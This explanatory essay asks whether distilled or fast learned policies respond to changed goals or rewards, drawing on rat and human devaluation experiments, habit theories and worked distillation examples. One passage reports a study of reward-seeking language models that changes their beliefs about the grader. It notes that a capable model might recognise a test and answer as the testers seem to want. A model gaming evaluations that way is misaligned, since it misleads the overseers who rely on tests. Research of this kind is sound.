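# Whether distilled or fast learned policies remain sensitive to changed goals or rewards

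## What does it mean for a policy to be sensitive to its goal?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the rule as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A driver who brakes at red lights follows a simple policy in which the state is the color of the light, and the probability of braking is close to 1 when the light is red. In current AI the rule is usually a neural network that maps camera images, game screens or text to actions.

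People train policies to bring about some result, and the result they want can change after training. Suppose engineers have trained a household robot on thousands of demonstrations of a person fetching a red mug from the kitchen counter, and the owner then asks for the blue bowl next to it. The robot may pick up the bowl, or it may pick up the mug as before. Nobody could have predicted which by watching it work, because fetching the mug had always been the right thing to do. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. An action may come from habit, from the pursuit of a goal or from both, so overt behaviour is a poor guide to its source (*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, 2026). The practical question is how to find out whether a robot will respond to a changed goal, preferably before the goal changes.

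### Rewards, planners and fast policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from the results of their own actions, expresses success as a number called the reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) separate reward, which indicates what is good immediately, from value, which specifies what is good in the long run. A position from which White can force mate in five moves has paid White nothing yet, but its value is high. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the value of a state s as the total reward an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

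V(s) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s, R is the reward in each state, and E is the average over any randomness. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is the same sum if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy.

A planner works out such values when it has to act. A satellite navigation system, for example, compares possible routes by travel time, and if its map shows a closure, it immediately picks another route. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of the psychology and neuroscience of choice, describes this procedure as searching a tree. The present situation is the root, each available action opens a branch, and the planner adds up the rewards along the branches to find the best one. To do this, it needs a model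 with two parts, one that predicts which state follows each action and one that gives the reward in each state. It also needs time, because the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable as the tree gets deeper.

A fast policy produces an action in one or a few passes through a network, without searching or reasoning about consequences. An experienced driver is a human parallel. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) points out that a learner plans each manoeuvre, while someone with practice changes gear automatically. One way to build a fast policy is to store an estimate of how much reward each action leads to and then look it up. Carvalho and colleagues call this caching, and note that the stored answers cover only certain questions.

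Another way is distillation, in which one policy (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another policy or planner (the teacher). Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. The largest student (270 million parameters) plays the legal move it scores highest, without explicit search. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set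 of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher.

The teacher can itself be a fast policy rather than a planner. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used teacher networks that had learned Atari video games from reward. Students with 15 times fewer parameters played about as well as these teachers. In one version the students copied the teacher's highest-valued action, in another its estimated value for every action, and in the most successful version a set of probabilities derived from those values. None of the three training objectives includes the game's own reward. In Breakout, a student trained only on its teacher's outputs reached 94.7% of the teacher's score.

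### Three ways to revise a goal

The word "goal" covers more than reward. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a reward, which is a quantity to maximise, from a goal, which is a state to reach, such as a position in a room or a certain view through the robot's camera. Either can change, or both can stay the same while the agent's beliefs about what earns reward change.

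The difference matters most when the policy is frozen, meaning that nobody trains it any further and its parameters stay as they are. A frozen network is a fixed function. The same inputs give the same actions, or the same probabilities of actions, whatever has happened in the world outside. A revised goal can therefore affect its behaviour only by way of its inputs. (For a network with a memory, or a language model with a long conversation in front of it, the inputs include what came before.)

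Suppose a warehouse changes its robots' reward, scoring them on undamaged parcels instead of speed. If the robots' networks are frozen and receive only camera images, the change has no effect on what the robots do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the network, so the score has no effect once training stops. The essay *Models don't get reward* explains that the model never "sees" the reward, and that training alters the model so that some actions become more likely. Another essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes this process as "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

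Some designers do feed the reward back to the network as an input, so its behavior can depend on the reward. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network, one that carries information forward from step to step, which receives its last action and the reward that followed. After enough training on many tasks, it can learn a new task through changes in its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has the same aim for language models and uses the transcript of earlier attempts as the memory. In *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation* (2021), a helper network examines records of an agent's recent steps and sets some of the agent's weights to suit a new task. When the researchers deleted the rewards from those records, performance became poor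 and erratic on tasks that differed in what they rewarded.

When the instruction changes, as in the example of the mug and the bowl, the goal is one of the network's inputs, given as a sentence, an image of the desired result or a simple label. Han and colleagues build their model around the difference between habitual action, which depends on the sensory observation, and goal-directed action, which depends on both the observation and the goal. A frozen network with a goal input can in principle respond to a new goal immediately. Rusu and colleagues' student network for ten Atari games is a crude version, in which the game's label selects which of ten output layers controls play. This works only for the ten games it was trained on. A network may also ignore its goal input. If every demonstration in the robot's training came with the words "fetch the mug", a network that ignored the words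 would have done just as well in training as one that used them.

The remaining possibility is a change in what the agent believes about the reward. This applies only to systems that represent the reward process in some way, which in practice means people and large language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a language model's beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents about which outputs the grader favours. In one of the simpler set-ups, one copy's documents say that users prefer one way of writing a loop and the grader favours another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming task. If each copy uses the loop its documents say the grader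 favours more often than the other copy does, the model's belief about the grader affected its code.

The documents reach these models through further training, so strictly speaking the models are not frozen, but that training includes no practice at the task and no score for it. A frozen language model could get the same information in its prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model might not treat a strange claim in a prompt as true, or might identify the claim as a test and respond as the testers seem to want. The chess network can't be given a message about what now counts as winning, because its input consists only of the board and a candidate move.

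We can therefore learn very little about a policy from some of its failures to respond. A frozen network that receives neither the reward nor any information about it cannot respond when the reward changes. A planner in that position would also fail, because it would keep searching with the old rewards. Before concluding that a fast policy ignores a new goal, we have to check that it received information about that goal.

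### Immediate sensitivity and relearning

If an agent learns that its goal or reward has changed and then behaves differently, the timing distinguishes immediate sensitivity from relearning. The agent shows immediate sensitivity if its behaviour changes before it has tried the old action again and experienced the new result. It has relearned if its behaviour changes only after further training or feedback on the action itself.

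Dolan and Dayan draw this distinction between planners and cached values. A planner represents the outcome explicitly and uses its current value, so its choices can change as soon as that value does. A cached value summarizes past rewards but is no longer linked to the outcome that produced them, and only direct experience can update it. The same contrast appears in research on human habits, where *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* describes habitual responses that change gradually, after repeated feedback about the outcome.

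*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) observes that most reinforcement-learning algorithms, with or without a model of the environment, can adapt to a new reward if they get fresh experience from the whole environment. An agent could recover this way even if its old policy stored nothing about what its actions were for, so the recovery is evidence only that its learning algorithm works. If behaviour changes before any such experience, the policy must already store some link between an action and its outcome, or between an instruction and the behaviour that fulfils it. This is why experimenters who use outcome devaluation, the standard test for habits in psychology, withhold feedback during the test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* explains that they do this to prevent further learning.

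Dolan and Dayan recount an experiment by Gläscher and colleagues in which participants first thoroughly learned which choices led to which situations, with no rewards involved. The experimenters then told them what each final situation was worth. Good choices at the very start of the rewarded phase could not have come from cached values, because the participants had not yet received any rewards to learn those values from. They must have combined their knowledge of the routes with what they had just been told about the rewards.

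When a policy's behaviour shifts after a goal or reward changes, the shift is immediate if the agent has not yet had a chance to discover, by acting, that the old action is no longer rewarded. If it has had that chance, the shift is relearning. This distinction does not depend on whether the policy is frozen or still in training. A frozen network with reward among its inputs may repeat the old action, receive a low reward and only then switch, which is relearning even though no weight has changed. Højmark and colleagues' models do undergo training, but a shift in their behaviour counts as immediate because they have had no feedback on the task since the change.

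### A hall with two doors

A small example has all the parts that such a test needs. An agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, worth 4, and the right door leads to outcome B, worth 2. Both outcomes are one step away, so distance favours neither. The agent trains until it reliably goes left. Then the value of A falls to 1 while B stays at 2, so the right door is now better.

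The agent has to find out about this change without going through the left door again. The experimenter can place it directly in the room with A and let it collect the 1 there, or tell it about the change if it understands language. The agent then returns to the hall and chooses a door, with no outcome in either room during the test. If it goes right on its first choice, it shows immediate sensitivity. If it goes left during the test, and goes right only after the outcomes are restored and it has collected the 1 a few times, it has relearned.

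The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 come from a test for reinforcement-learning agents that Van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Wan and colleagues later simplified. Its environments are larger than the hall and have two end points instead of rooms. A one-way boundary surrounds the end point whose reward drops. After the drop, the agent starts each training episode inside that boundary and cannot leave except by ending the episode, so it receives the new reward without repeating the journey there. Although only that reward has changed, the best direction of travel is now different almost everywhere outside the boundary. In the version that *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses, the agent gets no explicit signal that the task has changed and can detect the change only from the smaller reward.

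## How do devaluation experiments separate habits from goal-directed action?

A hungry rat may press a lever to get food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press simply because food followed presses in the past. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these possibilities by making the food unappealing to rats that had learned to press for it, then checking whether they still pressed. Nearly all later work on habits in animals uses some version of this outcome-devaluation test.

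### The lever and the spoiled food

Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of whether they pressed the lever. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they strictly alternated within each session.

Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then give the rat lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimental group was given an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the control group to the food they had received for free. In a final extinction test, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing. The experimental group pressed less than the control group.

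The rats had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so relearning cannot explain the difference. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* explains that the rats needed to know that pressing produced that particular food, and to be able to judge the food by their current tastes when deciding whether to press.

The control group is needed because illness alone might make a rat less active. Both groups fell ill and had eaten both foods, so neither illness nor familiarity with the foods explains the difference. The devaluation also has to take place away from the lever, because a rat that felt sick while pressing might come to avoid the lever itself and stop pressing even if it didn't know what the lever produced.

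Experimenters must also check that the food has lost its value. In a consumption test, the experimenter offers the food freely and measures how much the rat eats. If a rat keeps pressing the lever but also eats the food readily, its pressing is not evidence of habit, because it still wants the food. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Adams and Dickinson ran reacquisition tests, which bring the food back, and confirmed that the control group's aversion to the free food was about as strong as the experimental group's aversion to the earned food. This addressed the possibility that the experimental rats had pressed less only because their aversion was stronger.

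Many laboratories now use satiety instead of illness. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, each rat had an hour of unlimited access to the food it had been earning, in a separate cage, and then three minutes with the lever and no food. On another day, the same rat filled up on ordinary laboratory chow before the same test. A full rat may press less for any food, so the difference in pressing between the two days measures the effect of devaluation.

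Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that this difference is often largest early in the test. Because no food comes, the rats eventually stop pressing whether or not they still want it, and the difference disappears. An experimenter who counts presses over a long session may therefore classify a goal-directed rat as habitual.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

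Devaluation leaves the lever's connection to the food alone and changes what the food is worth. In the companion test, contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but pressing no longer causes it to arrive. Suppose a rat receives a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts to deliver pellets in 10% of the remaining seconds too. The usual measure of the connection is the difference

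ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

which falls from 0.1 to 0. The rat now loses nothing by resting, and a goal-directed rat should press less. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe a harsher version in which responding prevents the reward.

A habit should survive both tests, since a response that the lever triggers directly depends on neither the food's value nor whether pressing produces it. But during degradation food continues to arrive, and the rat has to learn the new arrangement from experience, so a fall in pressing may be relearning. The devaluation test is better evidence of immediate sensitivity, and Watson and colleagues note that most research in this tradition relies on it.

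In reversal learning, the action that used to be correct becomes wrong, and feedback continues throughout. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which rats run down a central track and turn left or right for food. The rewarded side changes without a signal, or the rats suddenly have to alternate sides. A rat can discover the change by turning left and getting no food, so an agent with only cached values would eventually switch too.

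After long practice, the rats run almost the same path every time. When the rule changes, their paths vary again, and they pause at the junction and turn their heads one way and then the other. Mugan and colleagues interpret this as a return to planning, which lasts until the rats have learned the new rule.

### What makes a rat insensitive

The rats in the 1981 experiment passed the devaluation test. Adams then found that the result depends on how long the animals have trained. Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Adams and says many later studies replicated it.

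Dickinson argued that long training produces habits by changing what the animal experiences, not through repetition itself. Early in training, an animal presses at a varying rate and gets more food when it presses more. An overtrained animal presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences this connection. If Dickinson is right, a schedule that weakens the connection from the start should make animals insensitive to devaluation without long training, and it does.

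On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns the rat little extra. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as much. Watson and colleagues report that interval schedules lead to insensitivity to devaluation more quickly, and that rats trained on two actions with two different outcomes do not form habits at all. One proposed explanation is that choosing between the actions keeps the animal tracking which outcome each one produces.

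A clear cue can make rats insensitive to devaluation sooner. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used a lever that slid into the cage at the start of every trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive when tested again after six sessions. In contrast, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, which worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule, were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. The number of sessions is therefore a poor predictor of insensitivity unless we also know the schedule and the cues.

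An animal can be sensitive to devaluation in some actions but not in others. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* measured lever pressing, licking, and food tray checks in mice. After prolonged training, the mice kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and tray checks remained sensitive to its value. An experimenter who recorded only the tray checks would have missed the lever-pressing habit.

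Watson and colleagues summarise rodent studies of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Loss of function in its inner (dorsomedial) part made actions habitual, while loss of function in its outer (dorsolateral) part returned habitual actions to goal-directed control. The second finding suggests that an overtrained rat still knows what it learned about the lever and the food, but that this knowledge no longer controls its pressing.

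Healthy animals can also switch between the two kinds of control. Watson and colleagues describe mice that learned to press the same lever for the same pellets on a ratio schedule in one context and an interval schedule in another. Their pressing was goal-directed or habitual depending on the context.

### The trouble with people

For a long time, only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), had shown that extra training makes people insensitive to devaluation. Participants pressed keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The 15 people who had trained for three days were less sensitive to this devaluation than the 16 who had trained for one.

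*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts by De Wit and colleagues, between 2011 and 2016, to obtain the same effect. In one experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing a left or right foot pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. Thirty-six students had two training trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33 trials with each. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and ran the test without any shocks. Responses fell by an average of 74% on the disconnected side and 2% on the other. The extra training did not significantly change this gap.

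The simple layout may have let people ignore one side of the screen, so the researchers put abstract patterns in the center for the next experiment. They also replaced the shocks with loud noises and gave three groups of 24 people 4, 48 or 96 trials per pattern. For the devaluation, they removed one earpiece. The overall effect of training on sensitivity to devaluation fell just short of significance. Habit theory predicts that sensitivity falls with more training, but the people given 96 trials, spread over two days, were no less sensitive than those given four.

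In a third experiment, 43 people learned which key to press for each of four symbols to win coins, with 160 repetitions for two symbols and 32 for the others. Instructions about a "stock market crash" then made some coins costly, and the symbols appeared in rapid succession. People did not make more mistaken presses for those coins when responding to the extensively trained symbols. The remaining two experiments repeated Tricomi's snack procedure, and neither reproduced her result.

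Sample size may explain the difference. The original study had 31 participants, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group for this reason. But their designs may also have made habits less likely to form. The avoidance tasks had two responses with two different outcomes, which is enough to prevent habits in rats. Tricomi's task also had two snacks, though, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

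Pool and colleagues (2021) tested overtraining in several laboratories and also failed to reproduce its effect. On average, their participants favoured the snack they still wanted, which would normally count as goal-directed behaviour. However, Watson and colleagues point out that about a third of the participants clearly favoured that snack, while the rest responded about equally for both. People with more worry and discontent became insensitive to devaluation sooner. Training may well produce habits in only some people, and a comparison of group averages could miss them.

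At least one method has since succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained participants with a phone game instead of in the laboratory, and longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. However, the people who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that habit strength simply accumulates with rewarded practice.

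The companion test has done no better. Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation also failed to detect habit formation in people.

### Taking away the time to think

If planning is slower than habit, people may form habits in these experiments and then overrule them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by controlling how long participants had to prepare each response. As *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* recounts, one group practised pressing four keys in response to four stimuli for 4,000 trials over four days. Another practised only until they had learned the associations, about 40 trials on average. Both groups then learned a revised rule that swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli.

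In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond at the same time as the last one. The stimulus could appear well before that tone or only just before it. When people had little time, those with long practice pressed the old key more often than those with short practice. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. This fits the idea that the long-practice group had formed a habit and could suppress it with enough time. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes later work by Martínez-López and colleagues, in which the overtrained group took longer to produce the new response even when they answered correctly.

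In Hardwick's test, however, the instructions changed which key was correct, and participants had to replace one response with another. No reward lost its value, so this was not outcome devaluation. Time pressure may therefore reveal old associations between stimuli and keys without revealing any insensitivity to what a response is worth.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests directly. They gave 57 people the same six days of training, with 1,440 trials each. Participants played a character named Sam, who contacted four organisations by phone or bicycle and was rewarded with pictures of people or nature. For 29 participants, Sam then became bored with one kind of picture, and they had to stop responding to the organisations that led to it. For the other 28, two organisations switched their preferred method of contact. Both groups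 had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

When the contact method changed, the results looked like Hardwick's. People gave old responses most often when they had less than half a second to prepare, and the rate fell by about 28 percentage points at the longest preparation times. When the picture lost its value, people correctly held back on about 83% of the relevant trials even with the least time. Extra time did not reduce the remaining errors. If anything, they rose slightly, though much of that rise came from two people who had apparently misread the instructions. Rafei and colleagues also computed an index that accounts for how often people responded when they should. On this index, more time helped a little after devaluation, but far less than after the contact method changed.

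One likely reason for the difference is that holding back is a different kind of task from switching. A person in a hurry who does nothing at all will score well on a devalued trial. The same person would fail if the trial required the other key. Memory also matters. Correct answers about which organisation led to which picture fell from 93% before training to 79% just before the devaluation test. People who remembered less also tended to discriminate less between valued and devalued pictures, so some of their apparent habits may have been forgetting. (The experimenters corrected errors in this knowledge before the test began.)

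### Cached values or mere repetition

There are two well-known explanations of what a habit is, and they disagree about whether it involves reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) identify habits with cached values. Carvalho and colleagues give the standard rule for learning such values. For a single press with nothing further to come, it reduces to

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the reward that just followed, and η sets how much one experience counts. Suppose that training has brought Q to 1. The rat then becomes ill from the food in another cage, and the food's true value drops to −1. The rat has not pressed, so nothing has updated Q, and the stored value is still 1 when the extinction test begins. A planner would look up what the lever produces, arrive at −1 and stop immediately.

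During the extinction test, r is 0. With η = 0.1, the stored value falls to 0.9 after one press and to about 0.35 after ten. It falls at the same rate for a rat whose food has not been devalued. The cached-value theory can therefore explain why an overtrained rat eventually stops pressing but shows no effect of devaluation.

In this theory, the brain has both a planner and a store of cached values, and whichever gives the more certain estimates controls behaviour. Cached values are unreliable at first because they take a lot of experience to learn. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but its calculations introduce errors. With long training in a stable situation, cached values become more reliable than planning, so overtraining should make behaviour insensitive to devaluation. If the situation keeps changing, planning should stay in control.

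Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) leave reward out of habits altogether. A habit in their account grows because the animal repeats an action in a situation, whatever the result. We can write this as

H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit, a is 1 if the animal performed the action and 0 if it did something else, and α is the rate of change. With α at 0.1, ten repetitions in a row take H from 0 to about 0.65. Reward affects the habit only indirectly, by giving the animal a reason to repeat the action in the first place. Cached values, in this theory, belong with planning on the goal-directed side.

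Both theories predict that overtraining will reduce sensitivity to devaluation, so Adams's finding cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ when repetition and reward vary separately. If two rats press equally often and one earns twice as much food per press, that rat's cached value for pressing should be twice as high, but its habit should be equally strong. In the extinction test, every unrewarded press lowers the cached value but, under the repetition theory, strengthens the habit.

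Hardwick's result does not separate the theories either, because the practised key was both the most repeated response and the most successful one. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* bears more directly on repetition. People had 600 milliseconds to respond, and models in which a habit strengthens with each repetition of a sequence explained their choices better than models without this assumption. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-game experiment, people who relied more on cached-value learning in a separate measure were more goal-directed after devaluation, whereas the cached-value theory would predict that they were less so. But Watson and colleagues note that the repetition theory still lacks direct experimental support.

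The failures to produce habits in people count against any simple version of either theory, in which enough practice shifts control to habit. Defenders of both can reply that the goal-directed system stayed in control. Miller and colleagues include an arbitrator that shifts the balance between the systems, and Watson and colleagues explain that this lets the theory accommodate the missing effect of overtraining. A supporter of cached values could point out that planning is very easy with two pedals and one live electrode, so the planner may never become the less certain system. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theories harder to test with devaluation alone, because a person who passes may have no habit or may have one and overrule it. Similarly, De Wit and colleagues suggest that patients with compulsive disorders, who often fail devaluation tests, may do so because of weak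 goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

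## Why would compressing a policy remove its response to a changed goal?

It has been hard to settle what a habit consists of, because nobody can directly read the value a rat has stored for pressing a lever. With an artificial agent, we can write down everything it has stored and calculate what it will do when the goal changes. The hall with two doors is small enough for us to do this by hand.

### Three agents in the hall

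As before, A (on the left) falls from 4 to 1 after training, while B (on the right) stays at 2. The agent encounters A's new value only inside A's room.

A planner has stored where each door leads and the reward for each outcome. In A's room, it changes the stored reward from 4 to 1. Back in the hall, it compares the rewards behind the two doors, 1 and 2, and goes right on its first choice.

An agent with cached values has only two numbers for the hall, 4 for going left and 2 for going right. The visit may change its stored value for being in A's room, but its learning rule revises the value of going left only after the agent has gone left. It therefore still compares 4 with 2 and goes left. If each trip to A moves the value of going left a tenth of the way towards 1, that value is 1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ after n trips. It is 2.05 after ten trips and 1.94 after eleven, so the agent switches doors on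 its twelfth choice, after relearning the value of going left.

The third agent is a distilled student. Suppose its teacher chose doors at random but favoured the better one, using the common softmax rule, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the value:

P(left) = exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) ≈ 0.88

The student has copied these probabilities, 88% left and 12% right, and still uses them after visiting A's room. Its teacher, using the new value for A, would go left only exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)) ≈ 27% of the time.

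The student has no stored value of 4 to correct after the visit. No one can work out the values from its probabilities either, because outcomes worth 102 and 100, or 1 and −1, would also have given 88%. The student also has no record that the left door leads to A, so even an exact report of A's new value would not affect its choice.

In practice the student may not even preserve the size of the gap between the values. Rusu and colleagues divided their teachers' values by 0.01 before applying the softmax, because training on sharper probabilities produced better students. With that setting, gaps of 2 and 0.1 both give the better action a probability above 99.99%.

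Engineers can resume training the student with the new reward, or update the teacher and have the student copy it again, but in either case the student is relearning.

### What the student is trained to match

Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the cross-entropy,

L = − Σₛ Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π_S(a | s)

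where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities of taking action a in state s, and the sums run over the states in the training data and the available actions. Many researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

L = Σₛ Σₐ π_T(a | s) log [ π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | s) ]

The two differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so a student whose probabilities equal the teacher's minimises both. Neither formula contains the reward R, so a change in reward can affect the student only through the teacher. In the hall, the KL divergence is 0 when the student goes left 88% of the time, and it stays 0 if A falls to 1, or to −1,000, as long as the training data come from the old teacher. If someone collects new data from the updated teacher, the divergence rises to about 1.0 and further training moves the student towards going left 27% of the time.

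The sums also leave out every state missing from the data. A teacher that nearly always goes left will rarely show what to do behind the right door, which the agent needs to know once A loses its value. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of choosing the training states in 1,000 random grid worlds. A student whose own actions determined where it went matched the teacher much better outside the usual states than one that followed the teacher's route, and it needed about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's score. The student still copies behaviour suited to the old goal, but it does so in more states.

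Some methods do bring the reward into distillation. Czarnecki and colleagues write the different versions as one formula with separate places for the copying term and the reward. Plain distillation leaves the reward's place empty, and most of the variants have a version that fills it with the true reward. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, by Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), uses the reward only as a weight:

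L = (1/M) Σᵢ ω(gᵢ) (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the teacher's action, âᵢ is the student's, M is the number of examples and ω(gᵢ) increases with the recorded return gᵢ. The student still learns by copying the teacher, though it copies profitable decisions more closely. In tests on Belgian grid data, the student reduced the wind farm's imbalance costs (charges for producing more or less power than scheduled) by 82%, compared with 93% for its teacher.

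This student receives the latest electricity price estimate as an input, so it can react when the price changes, but it has no input for the rule that turns prices into payments. If the grid operator changed that rule, the student would keep following the same policy until someone retrained it.

*WPT* (2025) trains a student driving policy with a second loss, the difference between the reward score of the student's planned path and that of the teacher's best path. The teacher and its world model, which predicts what will happen on the road, are then discarded, leaving a compact policy that can run in real time. The student has learned to choose paths that score well under the old reward, but it can no longer use the world model to compare paths under a new one.

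### Copying values instead of actions

A student could copy the teacher's values themselves by minimising the squared differences between the two sets of values. In the hall it would store 4 and 2, so it would be another cached-value agent. It would still go left after the visit to A's room, but later experience could correct the value it stores for each door.

Rusu and colleagues found that students trained to copy a teacher's action values played worse than students trained to copy its action probabilities. In the Atari game Breakout, students that copied values reached 33.9% of the teacher's score, against 94.7% for those that copied probabilities. The best action in these games is often only slightly better than the next, and a squared error gives such small differences little weight, so a student can have nearly correct values and still rank the actions wrongly. The gap was much smaller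 in Freeway and Pong, and in Q*bert both kinds of student outscored their teacher. Still, engineers who care only about the score have a good reason to copy the probabilities and discard the values.

Values matter more if learning continues. Wadhwania, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that policy distillation assumes learning will stop. In their setting, a team of agents combines what its members have learned into one policy and then keeps training. Each agent also has a critic, a network that estimates values and guides further learning. If the policy changes but the critic does not, the two no longer match in unfamiliar states, and the agent can forget what it has just gained. Wadhwania and colleagues therefore train a new critic along with the distilled policy. This should make relearning easier after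 the objective changes, although the new critic will at first estimate values for the old objective.

An experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues shows how badly copying can go when the teacher pursues the wrong goal. The agent starts in the middle of an 11-square corridor, with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left end. A good teacher always goes right, while an adversarial teacher always goes left.

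With the good teacher, students that copied its actions quickly reached the best possible score. With the adversarial teacher, every method based on copying actions failed. So did a method that took the true reward for each step but relied on the teacher's value estimate for everything after it. The method that still learned to go right gave the student the true reward plus a bonus, equal to the rise in the teacher's value estimate V from one state to the next. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, apart from the value of the starting state:

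Σₜ [ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ] = Σₜ rₜ − V(s₁)

The student's actions can't change V(s₁), so the policy that maximises this total also maximises the true reward. Bad advice from the teacher can slow the student down but can't change which policy is best.

A teacher trained for an old goal may be just as wrong as the adversarial teacher. However, the reward in the corridor never changed, and throughout training the successful student received the true reward for the whole episode, so the experiment concerns learning with feedback. It also gives little support to the idea that copying values protects a student, since one of the methods that used the teacher's values failed.

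Milder errors in the teacher also hurt students' performance. Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a teacher's preferred action in 25% of states, again in 1,000 random grid worlds. Students that copied this teacher fully scored about 2 to 4 points. Training them on the true reward as well raised this to about 6.5. Students that copied the teacher only in states where its expected return was higher than their own scored about 7, matching the teacher's full performance. A copying term can evidently hold a student back even when the student also receives the correct reward.

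### When the scene gives the goal away

So far the student has had no input for the goal. Giving it one may not help, because the training data can make that input useless.

A robot might be trained on 1,000 demonstrations, half with a mug on the kitchen counter and the instruction "fetch the mug", and half with a bowl on the dining table and the instruction "fetch the bowl". A student policy could get every demonstration right by following the instruction, or by ignoring it and reaching for whatever object it sees. Both policies would have the same loss, so testing them on these demonstrations couldn't tell them apart. They would differ only when someone put the bowl next to the mug on the counter and asked for the bowl.

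Information theory makes the argument exact. Let S be the scene, G the goal and A the action. The entropy H(G | S) measures how uncertain the goal remains once we have seen the scene. The conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) measures how much the goal helps to predict the action when the scene is already known:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G) = H(G | S) − H(G | S, A) ≤ H(G | S)

The first difference is the lowest cross-entropy a student can reach without the goal minus the lowest it can reach with the goal. In the example, each scene has only one goal, so H(G | S) is 0 and the difference must also be 0.

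A few exceptions in the data barely change this. Suppose both objects are always present, and 1% of the instructions in each scene ask for the less common one. H(G | S) is then 0.08 bits, and a student that ignores the instructions still gets 99% of the demonstrations right. With 10% exceptions, the entropy rises to 0.47 bits and the student gets 90% right.

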